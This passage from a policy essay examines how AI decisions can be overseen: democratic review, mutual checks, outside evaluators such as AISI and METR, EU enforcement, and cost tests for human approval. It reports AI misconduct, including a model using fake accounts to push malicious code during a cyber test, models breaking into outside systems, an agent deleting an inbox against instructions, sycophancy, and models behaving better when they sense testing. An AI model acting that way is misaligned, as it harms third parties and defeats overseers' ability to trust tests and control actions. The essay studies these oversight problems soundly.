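Under Green's two-stage proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, running experiments if there is none. The justification then goes to democratic review, and the agency can't adopt the system without approval. Elected representatives, and through them the public, could therefore block a system that a reviewer would have to accept.

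In the benefits office's experiment, reviewers could read 300 letters containing 30 planted errors, at the planned pace of 29 seconds each. If they caught six, the office would have to tell the council that its safeguard catches about a fifth of errors, and perhaps as few as a tenth, and few councillors would want to vote for such a safeguard.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports the idea but warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty. Reporting a number won't settle disagreements about what makes a refusal fair, even though people can agree on how to count wrong amounts.

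Something close to Green's proposal already exists for police technology. Since 2018, the police in Oakland, California, have had to publish an impact report and rules of use for surveillance equipment. A citizens' commission reviews these, and then the city council votes. Canada's federal departments must complete an impact assessment before using an automated decision system, though they largely assess themselves.

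The supplier of a generative AI model may replace it a month after the vote. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) therefore proposes rules with scheduled revisions, an approach taken from environmental policy. Committees inside government would have permanent officials and regularly invite outside experts, and their recommendations could go through a shorter procedure than ordinary legislation. Government, industry, academia, civil society and citizens would all monitor how well the rules worked, and academics and campaign groups would also have the job of challenging them.

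Reuel and Undheim criticise the EU's AI Act for tying "systemic risk" to a fixed amount of training computation (10²⁵ operations) with no provision for updating it. But the final Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold without a new law, so legislators had already accepted some need for updates.

Scheduled revision can still be too slow. If the supplier updates the model every two weeks, a committee that meets every three months will miss six or seven versions between meetings. The committee would do better to approve the tests that each version has to pass and let the office run them.

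### Overseers who check one another

Laux expects overseers to be incompetent or badly motivated some of the time, as the authors of constitutions expect of rulers. The argument comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that people can trust democracies because democratic institutions have distrust built into them. Laux turns this into six principles, which the benefits office could apply as follows:

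| Principle | At the benefits office | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish evidence that reviewers catch errors | Measures of fairness may look more certain than they are |
| Periodical mandates | Change the outside auditor every few years | The new auditor knows the system less well |
| Collective decisions | Have three officials decide hard cases | Members of a group can reinforce one another's errors |
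| Limited powers | Keep appeals away from the unit that runs the model | A less expert body may end up deciding |
| Accountability | Let claimants appeal and take the office to court | Claimants need to know the reasons first |
| Transparency | State in each letter whether a person read it | Information helps only if people can understand it |

The wider system includes reviewers and a second layer of auditors and appeal bodies, who can correct a decision or escalate it. This second layer catches errors and gives reviewers a reason to be careful.

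Laux has a good objection to the EU rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. If the purpose is accuracy, there should be a third. Suppose each checker recognises 90 percent of true matches, wrongly confirms 10 percent of false ones, and makes errors independently of the others. Two checkers who must both agree confirm only 1 percent of the false matches, but they also recognise only 81 percent of the true ones. A majority of three recognises about 97 percent of the true matches and confirms about 3 percent of the false ones. Colleagues with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from a third would be smaller in practice. I would still prefer the two-person rule where a false match could lead to someone being jailed.

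Laux's working example of a second layer is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022, it overturned the removal of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly put the cartoon in a bank of banned images, and software then removed copies of it automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 percent won, but Meta's reviewers reversed these removals one by one, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the board.

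The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. Meta also funds the board through a trust, which limits how much outsiders will believe it is independent. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* draws on earlier research to point out that people can trust an institution in some respects and distrust it in others. A user might trust the board to judge a cartoon fairly but doubt that it could make Meta change a profitable policy.

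Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the knowledge an overseer needs to spot an error comes largely from relations with fellow professionals, the system's developers and the people affected by the decisions. Committees and appeals don't provide this knowledge. An official learns what an odd file means by asking a colleague, but has less reason to ask when a confidently worded draft is already on the screen. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 percent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

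On this view, professionals can help choose data and monitor the model, and developers should watch them at work as well as interview them. The benefits office could start with a weekly half-hour in which officials discuss the strangest letters they have seen. Banks offers a theory but does not test whether such contact catches more errors. Such contact also gives nobody the power to stop a faulty run, so it can only supplement the other designs. In *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026) use an art installation to present oversight as something the public contests together.

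### Five views of the same letters

The benefits office could combine parts of these models. Suppose that a new version of its system has several faults, none of which a reviewer would be likely to notice:

| Who sees it | The fault | How the finding changes the system |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | The model reads "NA" in a file as "no answer", but one branch uses it for "not applicable" | They report it to the service manager, who stops automatic letters for that branch the same day |
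| Lawyers | The office's rule counts injury compensation as savings, and a court has just ruled that it doesn't count | They change the rule and add test letters, which every new version has to pass |
| Claimants' groups | People read "you may wish to send a payslip" as optional and lose their claims | They ask the complaints manager to suspend the sentence, then help rewrite it |
| The developer | The new version often drops the last paragraph of long letters | It withdraws the version and warns every office that uses it |
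| The regulator | Across several offices, one group of claimants gets more refusals than similar claimants | It orders the offices to stop automatic refusals until they explain or remove the difference |

For the claimants' group, a fast way to get an error corrected matters as much as finding the error. Suppose 20 people a day lose a claim because of the payslip sentence, and one in 20 of them goes to an advice centre. After ten working days, the centre has seen ten people with the same letter, and an adviser has probably noticed the pattern. By then, 200 people have lost their claims, and if the group's only right is to a written answer within two weeks, another 200 will lose theirs while it waits. The complaints manager therefore needs permission to suspend the sentence before discussing it.

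To find the difference in refusals, the regulator needs figures on a lot of decisions. Suppose the offices refuse 10 percent of claims from one group and 12 percent from another whose circumstances are similar. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two refusal rates that average *p*, an analyst needs roughly

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

decisions from each group. With *p* at 0.11 and *d* at 0.02, that comes to about 3,900 decisions per group. A small minority may not make that many claims at one office in a year, which is a good reason for the regulator to pool figures from several.

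The figures wouldn't show what caused the gap. If the office was sending requests for documents in only one language, a claimants' group could tell the regulator within a day, while the developer might spend weeks looking for the cause in the model.

### Slowness, shared duties and capture

Wider systems are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the rules for many high-risk uses will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years later. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal. Rahwan accepts that society in the loop works at the pace of legislation, not of single decisions. It can help decide how strict the benefits office should be, but it can't stop a run that sends 250 wrong letters an hour. Waiting for approval can also harm claimants if they are meanwhile waiting months for an official to process their claims by hand.

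With many overseers, each may also leave the work to the others. One person who reports a fault 60 percent of the time does better than five people who each report it 10 percent of the time, since even if the five act independently, the chance that any of them will report it is only 41 percent. They can also blame one another afterwards. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three technology companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, later blamed them too. Assigning each kind of fault to one named party reduces this problem, though new kinds of fault will still have no one assigned to them.

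The objection I find hardest to answer is that the strongest party could capture the system. Reuel and Undheim point out that companies have the most current knowledge of generative AI, partly because universities can't afford the computing power. Suppose the benefits office sets up a panel with equal seats. The supplier sends an engineer and two lawyers, while the claimants' group sends a volunteer taking time off work. Paying the volunteer and giving the group its own technical adviser would help, but the supplier would still know far more about the model.

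An organisation that could help govern AI can also come to need governing itself. In the *Communications of the ACM* article, Shneiderman named OpenAI among the industry-supported research centres that could contribute to better governance, but it is now one of the companies that most need governing.

Outsiders with no formal role in oversight can sometimes do more than those who have one. Shneiderman's example is the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group whose work led large companies to reduce racial and gender bias in facial recognition within two years. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from about 21 percent to under 2 percent. The group was able to embarrass the companies in public because it had a simple way to measure the bias, but nobody has an equally clear measure for omissions in an AI-written letter.

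Public bodies and companies have tried several parts of these models, including Meta's appeals board, Oakland's votes and public contributions to model rules. Xu and Gao's four levels and Rahwan's complete loop from public values to checks on compliance remain diagrams. Reuel and Undheim's committees and Banks's relations among professionals, developers and affected people are still proposals, at least as complete systems for overseeing generative AI.

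A ministry with twelve benefits offices could test a combined model fairly cheaply. It could introduce the new channels in six offices chosen at random, plant the same harmless faults in test letters at all twelve, and measure how long each office took to change the system. With so few offices, the test would detect only a large difference, but a ministry would need a large difference to justify the cost of the meetings.

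## Can outside bodies check the developers?

Benefits offices that share a model can rewrite their rules and retrain their reviewers, but they can't repair the model. If 500 organisations use it and each sends a false demand for money about once every five working days, together they send about 100 each working day. Each organisation may well treat its own letter as a one-off. Only the developer could recognise the letters as one fault, retrain the model and replace it for everybody.

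Some faults don't appear in the output a deployer sees. For 11 months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No customer could have noticed this, and the public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it in August.

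An outside body needs access to internal records and unreleased models, and staff who understand them, to find such a fault without relying on the developer to disclose it. It also needs enough independence to publish unfavourable findings, and those findings need to have consequences. The arrangements running in late 2026 all fall short on at least one of these requirements.

### Government institutes

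The best-known government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers give them access to models, often before release and with some safeguards switched off, and their staff test how much a model could help with, say, a cyberattack. Both institutes began with voluntary agreements, so a developer could decline. They have an advantage over private testers because the state pays them and can share secret information about real threats with them.

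One AISI test exposed a serious problem with Claude Mythos 5 and a weakness in the institute's own procedures. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

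AISI reported the incident on 4 August, and in October it and Anthropic each published an analysis. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested. If the second explanation is right, good behavior in tests may not carry over to actual use. If only Anthropic had investigated, readers might have heard only one of these explanations.

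### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. The most instructive review, dated 20 October 2026, concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment with several claims. The models probably lack strong abilities that they could hide. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models as of July was low, up from very low in February.

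Anthropic engaged METR to review one section of its Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

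The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

These two judgements are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned before testing, and that the tests always clear a safe model. If the tests catch nine in ten dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5 percent. If they catch only two in ten, it lowers the chance to about 4 percent. Someone could still call 4 percent low, but the tests would have contributed very little to that judgement.

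An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities also won't hold for long. Each new model can do more, so at some point the argument will have to rely on training and safeguards, and METR had doubts about both. In its March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already worried that models may notice when they are being tested, which would make good test results less reassuring.

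Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the August report. After reading them in the internal version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside experts who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about this safeguard, on which the argument partly rests, and could not have found out by how much. METR could tell them that the examples mattered, but that is much less useful than reading the examples themselves.

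### What a review by invitation can do

Anthropic chose the reviewer, the question and the documents, and could have stopped publication. METR still published a severe judgement, which is good evidence that a reviewer invited by a company can criticise it. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that the risk was high and a profitable model should not be released. Companies can also choose not to commission a review, which leaves the public with nothing to read.

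Invited reviews have led to some corrections. In a review released in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not dangerously automate research. The company had surveyed its staff about this and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the original report, but would probably have disagreed based on that report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

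A developer can discover problems just by preparing for an outside review. Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models into outside systems while it was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily, so a company with worse practices could have stayed out.

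Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get roughly the same access as Anthropic's employees. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

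METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows why redaction matters even without a veto. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews. Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors go faster.

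One discrepancy did come out between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. "About two" would have informed readers better, though the public statement was not false.

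A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR can publish that opinion but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

### Flaws and incidents

Independent researchers often find faults without being invited to look. In 2023, a group asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and after a while it began to print text from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Users could do nothing except stop using the product.

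Software companies have handled security reports this way for decades, but the system suits reports on AI flaws poorly. A biased or misleading answer may not count as a security bug, and a researcher who provokes dangerous answers on purpose may break the terms of service and lose their account. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared centre that passes reports on to developers. The centre would help because models from different companies often have the same flaw, and a report sent to one developer doesn't reach the others.

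Incident reports cover events that have already happened, and they usually come from the developer. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for initial reports as short as two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

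These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a 15-day deadline would not have shortened that time. The Californian definition is also narrow. It covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not include either the tip or 100 false demands for money a day. A developer would hear of those demands only if the offices reported them, and each office has seen just one this week.

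Some incidents need to be investigated as well as reported. METR investigated one involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president described the case to a US Senate subcommittee in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Aircraft accident investigators do similar work but, unlike METR, have a legal right to examine the wreckage.

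### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to having that kind of right. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. It can also evaluate a model, through the normal interface or by inspecting the source code, or appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

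A developer that refuses access for an official evaluation risks the same fine as one that breaks the substantive rules: up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million, so refusing an official evaluation could cost it much more than refusing one by METR.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks, test for them and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, generally expects them to use independent external evaluators. A company that builds its own product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about that model's developer. If the benefits office's supplier built its product this way, it could include the office's false demands for money in a complaint.

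The Act has gaps where METR's work has been most useful. Its duties for general-purpose models start when a developer puts a model on the market, so a model that a company uses only internally can fall outside them. Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, which the company does not plan to release. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A legal right to inspect source code is also of little use without people who can interpret what a model does, and the Commission has to compete with the developers' salaries to hire them.

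### Licensed verifiers and standing auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way around that shortage in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer would have to buy supervision from one of them. The private regulators would compete on cost and method, while the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that were too lenient with their clients.

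Private regulators have an incentive to be strict only if the government can credibly threaten to revoke their licences. Developers would prefer a lenient regulator, so without that threat, competition would reward leniency. The government therefore still needs enough good experts to notice when a private regulator is failing, though it may need fewer than it would to inspect every developer itself.

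Independent verification organisations are a milder form of outside check. In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a reason to take part, but an injured person could have found it harder to win a case because a private body had approved the product. The bill stalled in the senate's appropriations committee in May 2025. Legislators also dropped compulsory yearly audits from another California bill, SB 53, before it became law.

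Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants audits that continue year after year. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which was founded on the idea that AI companies should not assess their own work (Fortune, 2026). AVERI is a think tank and does not conduct audits itself. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

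*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the company as well as its models, a change Brundage also defends in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Examining the company makes sense because a test of the finished model would never have revealed that the filters were off for contractors.

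The proposal also grades the audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a scale on which assurance rises from limited to very high as auditors get more access and examine more. Customers could then distinguish an audit based on a week of tests on a public interface from one based on a year inside the company. If governments don't require audits, Brundage hopes that insurers and business customers will.

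By late 2026, developers were promising outside checks more readily than legislators were requiring them. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic was also using the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A federal law might change this, though not necessarily by making checks stricter. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

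### Who pays the auditor?

Financial auditors have the same problem, because the company that wants a clean report also pays for it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits, and the factories then polluted less.

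AI developers could pay into a similar pool, and a second team could repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would be harder, because few teams are qualified. METR avoids the problem of fees in part by working unpaid, as it did when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1. But METR (2026) notes that Anthropic could review and edit the evaluation's text before METR approved it.

Outside bodies can lose their independence through social ties as well as money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires auditors to be. Accenture has a different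 conflict because it also sells services built on Anthropic's models.

The small number of experts makes this worse, because people who understand the most advanced models have usually worked, studied or lived alongside the people who build them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude a large share of the competent reviewers. Making more of the work repeatable would be a better response. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR's tests came with full instructions, a less well-connected team could repeat them, much as the second auditors in Gujarat repeated the first auditors' tests.

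Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisor home, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Six people also can't follow everything at a company of that size. If the evaluators lost their access, they could say so publicly, which would embarrass the company, but a bank supervisor with a serious worry can turn to the regulator's legal powers.

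### Secrets and certificates

Anthropic's defence of its redactions has some merit, because details of how it trains models faster could help every other developer do the same, including less careful ones. But Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also decides what counts as commercially sensitive, and it benefits if embarrassing evidence falls into that category. One remedy would be to let a second outside body, with no commercial interest, read the redacted passages and say whether they support the published conclusion.

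In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists reach their own conclusions and lets competitors copy the safeguards that work. If evaluators publish only a judgement, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one, and a company can choose a lenient evaluator.

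Cotra also doubts that there is much to audit yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can compare accounts with bank statements under detailed rules, but an AI auditor without such rules may only confirm that a company followed its own procedure, even if that procedure is inadequate.

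ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management, lets a company show that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its processes. Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025, and the contractor filters were off from that May. The certificate covered how the company manages AI, not whether every filter was running, but a buyer who saw it in a sales brochure could easily have assumed that they all were.

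Brundage proposes developing standards and audits together, since auditors learn what to measure by trying. Cotra would put investigation first and certification later, which seems safer while experts still disagree about what makes a good test. Even without a science of misalignment, a licensed verifier could start by checking amounts, deadlines and blocked payments, which people already know how to test.

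The benefits office can't inspect its developer, but before it signs a contract it can ask which version of the model the outside auditors examined, what they had access to, who could change their report, and what the developer did about the worst finding. If the auditors saw an earlier version through a public interface for ten days, the office should plan its own sampling as if there had been no audit.

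## When should a person still approve each decision?

Officials at the benefits office can't properly read all 2,000 letters a day, but they could read 100. Approval by a person makes most sense where nobody can undo the decision, where people disagree about the right decision, where the claimant should be heard, or where the law requires it.

### The case for keeping the reviewer

Checking a sample of letters the next day is too late if one of them has given a claimant's address to a violent former partner. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that, under the EU's AI Act, checking afterwards is not enough if an action's irreversible effects would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its examples of actions that may need a check beforehand include sending emails to outsiders, moving money and changing live databases. While an agent waits for approval, the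 software can hold back only the steps that depend on the unapproved action and let the agent continue its other work. For example, an agent waiting for permission to change a payment could still ask the claimant for a missing payslip.

The software also has to block the action until a person approves it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. Asking for approval after an irreversible act is notification rather than control, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

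Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Suppose the office may cancel a debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Two careful officials can read the same file and disagree about whether losing a car counts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that even one person's standard can change when checking agents' work. When an official approves a disputed judgement, somebody with the authority to make it has made it and can defend it on appeal, though approval doesn't make it correct. But officials are inconsistent, and a claimant's result shouldn't depend on which one decides. Written examples of past decisions would help officials be more consistent.

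A claimant who is about to lose income should also get a hearing from an official who can still change the result. At the hearing, the claimant can explain things that no check of the file would reveal, such as that a payslip is missing because the employer never issued it.

Sometimes the law requires human review. Under the EU's data protection rules, a token review isn't enough. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

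### A simple cost test

Most letters raise none of these issues. For them, the office can ask whether adding a reviewer after the automatic check prevents more loss than it costs. Four numbers matter:

- *p* is the chance that an action is harmful and has passed the automatic check.
- *s* is the share of those harmful actions that the reviewer stops.
- *L* is the loss from one harmful action.
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one action.

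Without a reviewer, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With one, it is *c* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. The reviewer is worth having when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and would get through without review, and the reviewer stops 5 percent of those, about the same share as the tired testers in Anthropic's experiment. Each review costs $0.50, or one minute at $30 an hour. If a harmful action costs $50,000, review saves an average of $0.25 per action, which is less than it costs. If a harmful action costs $1 million, review saves an average of $5 per action. The two break even when a harmful action costs $100,000.

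More careful review costs more, but it can be worthwhile even when each harmful action causes a smaller loss. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each action costs $3 per action. If they stop half of the harmful actions, the review is worth its cost when the loss from each harmful action exceeds $60,000.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. The rule implies that no single confidence threshold suits every field. At the benefits office, 99 percent certainty may be enough for a claimant's phone number but not for their bank account number.

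Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly hold back one harmless letter in 100 and each delay costs $20, that adds an average of $0.20 to the cost of each review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes such errors in its version of the test. It also shows that when reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, they should get the ones where review is expected to save the most, and stop once the expected saving reaches zero, even if they have time left.

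A simulation of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, suggests that choosing which cases to review well can save a lot of money. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compared reviewers who chose cases by risk alone with reviewers who also followed up errors flagged by an AI. Even when an ordinary check succeeded 90 percent of the time, choosing by risk alone typically cost 2.5 times as much as the combined approach. The advantage shrank when flags took longer to check. In the runs that varied this time, choosing by risk alone cost 8.0 times as much if checking a flag took two and a half minutes and 4.2 times as much if it took ten. Real caseworkers might take longer or accept false flags.

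The basic test treats every action as separate, but an agent can build on its own mistakes. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a conceptual model in which unreviewed errors spread. If *h* is the harm from an unreviewed action before any spread and *β* measures how strongly errors spread, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is

(*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*),

provided the result lies between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, *h* is a third of the cost of review. The basic test would say to review nothing, but the model says to review about a fifth of the actions. The numbers are only illustrative, but they give a reason to put some checks early in a long task.

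### What the test leaves out

The office pays for the review, but the claimant bears most of the loss. If the office counts only the cost of sending a corrected letter, hardly any review will pass the test. *L* has to include the claimant's rent arrears and the weeks spent correcting the mistake.

The office may also have only a rough idea of *p*. If harmful actions get through once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10,000, the reviewer is worth ten times as much, and the office would need a lot of letters to tell these rates apart.

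Dignity and responsibility don't fit into the formula. Suppose the office correctly refuses a claim that no person has considered. The test records no loss, but the claimant may still feel badly treated, and no official can say they made the decision and explain why. The office could assign a number to these harms, but it would be making the number up. It makes more sense to first decide when the office owes the claimant a person's judgment, and use the test for the remaining decisions.

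### Three arrangements in eight organisations

Organisations already vary oversight by task. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied how eight organisations, in regulated and unregulated settings, put the human in the loop for generative AI. They found three arrangements:

- In "AI Recommendation", the end user checks the output.
- In "AI-Supported Work", people do the core work and the AI contributes within structured checkpoints.
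- In "AI-Led Workflows", the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and handle the exceptions.

Their framework links six characteristics of a task to the oversight arrangement that organisations consider workable, and they use it to explain why applying the same oversight to every task fails. This supports choosing the oversight for each type of letter separately, rather than once for the whole office. But the organisations themselves judged what was workable, and a manager may consider an arrangement workable because it is cheap and its errors stay hidden. A study of eight organisations also can't show that following the framework reduces errors.

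*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses only two characteristics, risk and complexity. Suppliers of agents also vary the controls by task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's system can also let a person change an action, which is more useful than only approving or rejecting it when a single detail, such as the amount, is wrong.

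### Approving plans instead of steps

A person can approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each step. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that many developers already put most of their effort into the plan. Some have several agents work on a plan and use their disagreements to find weak assumptions. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also planned carefully to avoid repairs later, though they couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed.

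Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they judge them better. A plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one to get a tidier version. If ten plans in 100 have a serious flaw, a user who rejects 39 at random will catch about four of the flawed ones, while a user who rejects only the flawed plans will catch all ten with a much lower rejection rate. To compare reviewing plans with reviewing single requests, researchers would have to plant the same dangers in both and count how many dangers reviewers caught in each.

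Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, found that software practitioners often reviewed plans carelessly. Of the ten they interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their time or went through the review quickly, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

They then built Waypoint, a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests so that developers can comment on each one. Sixteen developers planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the normal plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, the developers made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with 6 in the normal mode, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7. They took an average of 18.0 minutes to review and revise a plan with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes in the normal mode.

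The developers felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. With 16 people and three questions per quiz, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, a rise in confidence without a measurable gain in understanding is a little worrying.

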